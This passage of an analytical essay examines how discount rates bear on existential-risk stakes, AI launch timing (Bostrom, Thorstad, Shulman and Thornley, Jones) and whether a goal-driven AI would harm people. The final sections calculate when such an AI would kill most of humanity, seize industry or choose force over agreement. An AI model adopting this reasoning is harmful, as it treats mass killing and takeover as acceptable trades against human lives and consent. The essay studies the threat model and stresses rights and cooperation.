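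A known discount rate reduces this reliance on improbable hypotheses, because it limits how large the payoff can be. At 1 percent a year from today, the low-hazard hypothesis adds almost nothing. If settlement by simulated minds started in 1,000 years, the research would be worth about 5,000 units, so the agent would need a credence of at least one in 5,000 in that future to prefer the research. If settlement started in 100 years, a credence of one in 40 million would be enough. In both cases, p remains tiny.

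In a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the calculation counts wonderful futures but leaves out equally terrible ones. A future with 10^25 suffering minds around each star would be as bad as the simulated scenario is good. Tarsney assumes that the average of all outcomes short of the best scenario is not negative. But by his figures, such a disaster would make that average negative if it were only about 3 × 10^−16 times as likely as ordinary biological settlement.

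The whole calculation could still come out positive, because the good extreme would outweigh the bad one if it were clearly more likely, and Friedman and colleagues think it could well be. But the sign then depends on a comparison between two extreme and very uncertain possibilities, and the minimum credences in the table provide no information about that comparison.

Their other main complaint is that the model starts decay only after a difference has lasted a thousand years. A skeptic who doubts that anyone can make a lasting difference will not accept that. In principle p covers this objection, since it is the change in the chance that humanity survives those thousand years. But somebody has to estimate p, and the best forecasters do little better than chance after a few years. The estimate from hours of labor also assumes that effort helps on balance, although it could do harm.

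They also doubt that most people who worry about extinction rely on such small numbers. If the world's seven billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy 280 billion years of life. (Friedman and colleagues give 28 billion, apparently by mistake.) If $1 million of research reduced the chance of such a catastrophe within those people's lifetimes by 10^−7, it would save 28,000 expected life-years, almost three times what the supplements achieve. The research would be the better choice at any ordinary discount rate, even if nobody ever left Earth. If p were 2 × 10^−14 instead, the expected benefit would be about two days of one person's life.

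### Does persistent risk remove the astronomical stakes?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should care less about preventing it than they usually do. His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

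In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of value, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 20 percent, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survivors can expect five centuries of value, including the present one. If the risk is 2 percent, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect fifty centuries. Multiplying the added chance of survival by the expected value gives a tenth of a century in both cases. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk were 20 percent before the cut.

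Value growth raises these figures, but it also makes them fall faster as the assumed risk rises. With cubic growth, the benefit of cutting this century's risk is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of the risk. Thorstad suggests that high risk could replace pure time preference in some philosophers' arguments, because uncertainty about survival already discounts the future. But a 20 percent risk per century is only 0.22 percent a year, which is lower than many of the pure rates that economists defend.

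The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Supporters of this view call the present the time of perils. They argue that humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to control it, and that the risk will fall sharply if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the astronomical stakes, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If every century has the same value, and the risk per century is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the benefit falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the benefit is back to a tenth of a century.

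Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a fall in risk weak. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. Aschenbrenner has modelled how richer societies might spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that new technology drives most of the risk, and that safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct them towards Earth.

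Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord, one of the pessimists, puts them at one in 10,000 over the next century, and all risks together at one in six. An engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. The distance between stars might offer some protection, but only after many millennia. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks.

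As Thornley points out in *Summary*, the constant hazard in Tarsney's model begins only after a thousand years, so the model is compatible with a temporary period of danger over the next few centuries. Tarsney calls the hypothesis of such a period plausible but speculative. He observes that people a century ago could not have imagined most of today's gravest risks, and that later technology may bring others.

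If value grows cubically, a temporary period of high risk does much less damage to the stakes. In one of Thorstad's models, the i-th century is worth i³ times the present one. Suppose risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 100 billion times as much as the present century, compared with 16 times without growth. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is still worth more than two million times as much as the present century. Thorstad would object that such growth is unlikely to begin so soon or continue so steadily.

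Uncertainty also helps the defenders of high stakes, who do not have to show that the danger will pass. Even a 1 percent credence in the two-century version would leave nearly a billion centuries of expected value. Thorstad's argument is strongest against someone who is confident that the risk will stay high, or who refuses to base decisions on unlikely hypotheses. If an agent maximizes expected value and is unsure about future risk, the argument mainly shows how much the case for high stakes depends on the safer possibilities.

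Persistent risk matters less to someone who already discounts heavily. At a pure rate of 0.1 percent a year, adding a permanent 20 percent risk per century raises the combined rate to 0.32 percent and divides the frontier's total by about 109. At a pure rate of 1 percent, the same risk raises the combined rate to 1.22 percent and divides the total by only 2.2.

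## Whether the next few centuries justify drastic action

Suppose an agent cares about nothing except expected discounted welfare. It is considering a drastic action, one that imposes a large, near-certain harm on people now to raise the chance of securing future resources. Let V be the present value of those resources, H the present value of the harm, and Δp the amount by which the action raises the chance of success. The agent acts if

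Δp × V > H.

If people now lost everything, the loss would be at most the value of eight billion people who replace themselves forever, which is 8 × 10⁹/δ, or 800 billion units at a discount rate of 1 percent. This upper bound on H is generous because it includes all later generations on Earth as well as the people alive today. At that rate, someone with 40 years left to live would lose about 33 units by dying, while the bound works out to 100 units per person.

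### The prize compared with the loss of everything

The table shows V divided by this bound for four prizes that begin in 100 years. It uses the earlier estimates of 10^25 simulated minds or 1.7 × 10^23 biological people living on the Sun's full output, and 300 million people per star for settlers on planets. At the break-even rate, the prize equals the bound.

| Prize | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | Break-even rate |
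|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated minds using the Sun | 1 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^12 | 35% |
| Biological people using the Sun | 2 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^11 | 31% |
| Planetary settlers at light speed | 3.4 million | 1,400 | 0.2 | 4.0% |
| Planetary settlers at a tenth of light speed | 3,400 | 1.4 | 0.0002 | 1.1% |

(The thinning of the galaxy's disc would more than halve the 3.4 million.)

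At a 5 percent discount rate, the agent would sacrifice everything people have to raise the probability of success by about one in eight trillion if the future holds simulated minds. If the future instead holds settlers who spread slowly and live on planets, the agent would refuse even if the sacrifice made success certain, because success would be worth only about one five-thousandth of what people would lose.

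Most of this contrast comes from how much of a star's light each outcome uses. A single star whose whole output supports people is worth far more than thousands of stars with a few hundred million settlers each. Whether those people are simulated or biological makes little difference at this scale.

Raising the discount rate also reduces the value of a frontier much more than the value of full use of the Sun, relative to the population that the agent might sacrifice. Full use of the Sun and that population both provide constant streams of value, so the 1/δ in each cancels when we divide one by the other. Only the factor of e^(−100δ) from the 100-year wait remains. A frontier's value has three more powers of δ in its denominator. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 5 percent therefore divides the ratio for the Sun by 134 and the ratio for the slow frontier by 17 million.

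The date when industry captures the Sun's output matters more than the exact number of minds. If that took 1,000 years, the break-even discount rate for simulated minds would fall from 35 to 3.5 percent. An agent with a 5 percent rate would therefore need fairly fast industrial growth for the Sun's output to justify such a sacrifice. With a 1 percent rate, even a gain that took a thousand years to arrive would be worth tens of billions of times the loss.

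Under this rule, the next few centuries can justify almost any sacrifice, but only if people or minds will use most of a star's light by then. If an agent ignored everything after year 500, simulated minds around the Sun would keep 98 percent of their value at a 1 percent discount rate and a third of it at 0.1 percent. The slow frontier depends far more on later years. At 0.1 percent, its value is 3,400 times the bound when the agent counts all years, but only 2.6 times the bound when the agent stops at year 500. At 1 percent, stopping there lowers its value from 1.4 times the bound to 0.8.

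### How much delay a reduction in risk is worth

Discounting also changes the kind of drastic action an agent favors. In 2003, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This implies that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the total, as expected if the resources last for roughly a billion years.

At a discount rate of 1 percent, postponing everything by a year loses 1 percent of its value, ten million times as much as on Bostrom's figures. A percentage point of risk is then worth about one year. The size of the prize makes no difference, because delay and risk both reduce it by a proportion. If the chance of success is p, the longest delay worth accepting to raise it by one point is

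ln(1 + 0.01/p)/δ.

A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success justifies a longer delay when success is less likely to begin with. At a 1 percent discount rate, going from 99 to 100 percent is worth a delay of one year, going from 50 to 51 percent is worth two years, and going from 10 to 11 percent is worth nine and a half.

Now suppose that securing the resources requires one dangerous step, such as launching a very powerful AI, and that safety work reduces the danger at a rate k. If the risk is P at the moment of launch, waiting slightly longer gains kP and loses δ(1 − P). The agent should launch when these are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

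P = δ/(δ + k).

The next table assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so k is about 0.105.

| Yearly loss from delay | Delay worth going from 99% to 100% | Risk at which to launch | Wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million | 169 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
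| 1% | 1 year | 9% | 17 years |
| 5% | 10 weeks | 32% | 4 years |

A hazard that continues during the wait, such as nuclear war, adds to δ and shortens the wait further.

An agent that barely discounts the future could support holding back a dangerous technology for more than a century, even if everyone alive died without its benefits. An agent with a 5 percent discount rate would accept a one-in-three chance of losing all the cosmic resources it could reach rather than wait longer than four years. The stakes for this agent are still trillions of times what people have now, so it might take extreme measures to remove whatever was slowing it down. Bostrom's conclusion that safety should come before speed therefore does not hold for an agent with an ordinary discount rate.

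### The best launch date for people already alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a related conclusion about haste by counting only longer lives for existing people, not future generations. Bostrom assumes that existing people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. When the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

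These thresholds ignore discounting, which shrinks the prize. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the 97 percent threshold drops to 44 percent. A 1.8-fold prize is tiny compared with the trillionfold prizes above, which depend almost entirely on people or minds that do not yet exist.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and let a year of life after the launch be q times as good as one before it. Expected discounted life-years are highest if the launch takes place when the risk falls to

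P = [m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/q]/(m₀ + δ + k).

If q is 1, the top line reduces to m₀ − m₁, so a higher discount rate lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. This is the opposite of its effect on an agent pursuing cosmic resources. Each year of life is as good before the launch as after it, so the only loss from waiting is the extra years that people who die before the launch would miss. Most of those years are far in the future, so discounting reduces their value. A disaster at launch would take away years in the near future, which are discounted very little.

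The delays below come from Bostrom's tables, except for one corrected figure.

| Initial risk and yearly safety progress | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
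| 95% risk, falling 1% a year | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years |
| 50% risk, no progress | Launch now | Never | Launch now |

(Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31. A forum commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Bostrom notes that discounting switches from favoring a later launch to favoring an earlier one once life after the launch is sufficiently better. By the formula, this happens when q is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k. Life after the launch has to be only 1.23 times as good as life before it if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, or about 3.4 times as good if it removes 1 percent. When q is enormous and m₀ is negligible, the formula becomes δ/(δ + k), the same as for the agent pursuing cosmic resources. In both cases, the agent is impatient because each year of waiting gives up a year of something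 much better than the present.

In most of the paper's more detailed models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system and make the fastest progress on safety. Giving less weight to additional years of life lengthens most delays somewhat. Waiting longer would also make more sense if people were less likely to die in the meantime. Bostrom calculates that if aging-related decline were about to slow by 90 percent, people could wait through 50 years of safety work with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten.

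The best launch date also varies between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off makes the best date earlier. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development and a permanent ban.

### Objections to counting only existing people

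The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing while denying that he recommends it. Häggström also thinks the model ignores what people want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people also care about later generations for those generations' own sake. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper.

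On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint about the comparison with risky surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas in the model a planner decides for everyone by adding up years of life. Bostrom answered that patients, too, can use an analysis of the options before deciding. He described concern for existing people as one part of a more complex moral view that he might endorse, and said that people's wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

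Another LessWrong user, habryka, objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in distant ages. habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy until they die.

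Arithmetic can partly show how much this matters, and the commenter who corrected Bostrom's table tried the calculation. If people will give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations, then with an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the selfish plan. Under the same assumption, every delay in the undiscounted table becomes at least four years. This is strong evidence that the shortest delays depend on giving future generations no weight, although discounting would reduce both the years given up and the benefit to later people.

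The same critic raised a problem that applies to any rule based only on totals. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as certain death for 97 percent of people, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, though it is arguably better for humanity because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that killing a random group may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

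### Paying for safety without the far future

Some reductions in catastrophic risk are worth their cost even without counting the value of cosmic resources. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a decade of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They judge that these measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

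That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later. Even at a discount rate of 7 percent a year on money, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

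The estimate of 0.1 points is a judgment, which they defend by supposing that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. It has some margin for error, since 0.062 points would cover the cost. The discount rate has little effect because the benefits come so soon. A rate of 7% a year halves a benefit ten years away, but divides one 100 years away by almost 900.

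The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a similar comparison. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. The best share of income to spend depends on how well the spending works, how large the risk is and how much people value the rest of their lives. Jones writes s for that share and shows that

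s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining lifetime divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of income.

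In Jones's full model, the best level of spending is far higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP a year in the central case. That case assumes a 1 percent risk over a decade. Money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Across a range of assumptions, the best level averages over 8 percent of GDP, though it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The model discounts later welfare by about 1 percent a year and gives no weight to future generations.

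The same concern for existing people can also favor taking risks. In slides that summarize related work, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone once, at the start. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, people should accept up to a 33 percent chance of death. If the benefits of consumption fall off faster, the limit drops to 2 percent or less, because people would rather have more years of life than more goods. But if the AI also halved ordinary death rates, even they would accept about 25 percent. As in Bostrom's model, the case for taking the risk rests mostly on longer lives.

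Shulman and Thornley conclude from such results that the argument from future generations "overshoots" politically, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people now for minuscule reductions in risk. At a 5 percent discount rate, an agent pursuing simulated minds around the Sun would value the same 0.1-point reduction, applied to the risk of losing that whole prize, at eight billion times everything people have. No democratic government could act on such a figure for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight. If so, the cosmic prize would add little to public spending decisions, though it could still tempt an agent that did not need votes.

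### Would a discounting AI leave people alone?

PhilGoetz expected a discounting AI to neglect space but spare most people on Earth. Whether he was right depends on what the AI thinks a star can support. At his discount rate of 6.9 percent, a benefit 100 years away counts for 1/1,024 as much as the same benefit today. If the AI could gain only the slow settlement of other planets, the value of that settlement would be about 1/90,000 of the value of what everyone on Earth has. In that case, the AI would have little reason to leave and no reason to kill most people first, as he expected.

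If an AI's goal is to run simulated minds around the Sun, success would be worth 1.2 trillion times what everyone has. Killing 90 percent of people would then be worthwhile to the AI if it raised the chance of success by more than one in a trillion, or if it brought success forward by a third of a millisecond. The AI would still go into space, because its solar collectors would have to be there. The value of success determines both whether the AI expands and whether it kills, so a discount rate that lowers this value enough to make killing unattractive also removes most of the reason to expand.

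At intermediate discount rates, whether drastic action is justified depends on whose losses the AI counts. With slow planetary settlement and a 1 percent discount rate, killing 90 percent of people would have to raise the chance of settlement by 65 percentage points if the AI counts the descendants its victims would have had. If it counts only the remaining 40 years of each victim's life, 21 points would be enough.

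An AI that weighted all times equally, the kind PhilGoetz feared, would have even more at stake, but it would also have a reason for patience that a discounting AI lacks. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, waiting a thousand years to win people's agreement would lose a millionth of the total value, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a disastrous conflict by slightly more than that. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, the same wait would lose practically everything, so discounting makes the peaceful approach less attractive even though it lowers the stakes.

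Carl Shulman made a broader version of this point in a reply to PhilGoetz. He noted that people had proposed discounting to stop cost-benefit analysis from requiring large sacrifices for future generations, and said that this fails because growth might be much faster than expected. His examples were exotic, including the creation of new universes, but the table shows that one star and a century of fast industrial growth are enough to make discounting fail in this way.

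### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule treats killing someone only as a loss of future welfare. On many moral views, people have rights that no gain in welfare can override, and the discount rate has no bearing on those rights. Other views allow a right to be overridden when enough is at stake. Discounting reduces the stakes, but often by too little to rule out the violation. Suppose that harming people is permissible only if the expected benefit is a million times as large as the harm. For simulated minds at a 5 percent discount rate, sacrificing everything would then require a gain in probability of about one in eight million, instead of one in eight trillion. A bid for power that succeeded even occasionally could meet that standard.

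Doubts about acting on tiny probabilities have a similar weakness. An agent that ignored any probability below one in a billion would no longer sacrifice the world for a one-in-a-trillion gain in probability. But it might still do so for a gain of several percentage points, and seizing control of the world's industry could plausibly offer that much. Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 5 percent increases the smallest gain that would justify total sacrifice, but only 134-fold.

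Cooperation is often a better way to secure the same resources. Giving every person a thousand times their present energy use would take one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output. At a 5 percent discount rate, the agent would lose as much from this as from a delay of about three-hundredths of a second. An agent seeking the Sun's resources could therefore make everyone on Earth very rich in exchange for their consent. Sharing the cost can also make protection from disaster easier to fund. Shulman and Thornley point out that a group of countries could justify a trillion-dollar program that would be too expensive for the United States alone.

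The main drawback of cooperation is delay, which matters more at higher discount rates. For example, force might succeed now with a probability of 60 percent, while an agreement might take ten years to negotiate and then succeed with a probability of 95 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the agreement is worth 86 percent of the immediate prize, compared with 60 percent for force. At 5 percent, the agreement is worth only 58 percent, so the agent narrowly prefers force. This calculation leaves out the harm to people, which the agent's decision rule counts but which is trivial compared with the prize. Offering such an agent a quicker agreement would do more to prevent violence than offering a more generous one.

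Finally, the agent's forecasts may be wrong. A gain of one in eight trillion is far too small to estimate, and the agent could easily mistake a harmful action for a slightly helpful one. Shulman and Thornley describe a related danger in the race to build AI. If several groups could launch a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go first. An agent whose own calculation favors drastic action should suspect that it has underestimated the risk in the same way.

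Checking a forecast takes time, so the discount rate determines how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of securing the Sun's resources peacefully. It is 85 percent confident that a violent plan would raise the chance to 60 percent, but if it is wrong, the plan would cut the chance to 10 percent. Acting immediately gives a 52.5 percent chance. If a study could first reveal whether the plan would work, the chance would be 58.5 percent. The study would be worth a wait of up to 108 years at a 0.1 percent discount rate, 11 years at 1 percent and about two years at 5 percent. If the study took five years, the agent with the 5 percent rate would skip it and attack at once, with a 15 percent chance of an irreversible mistake.
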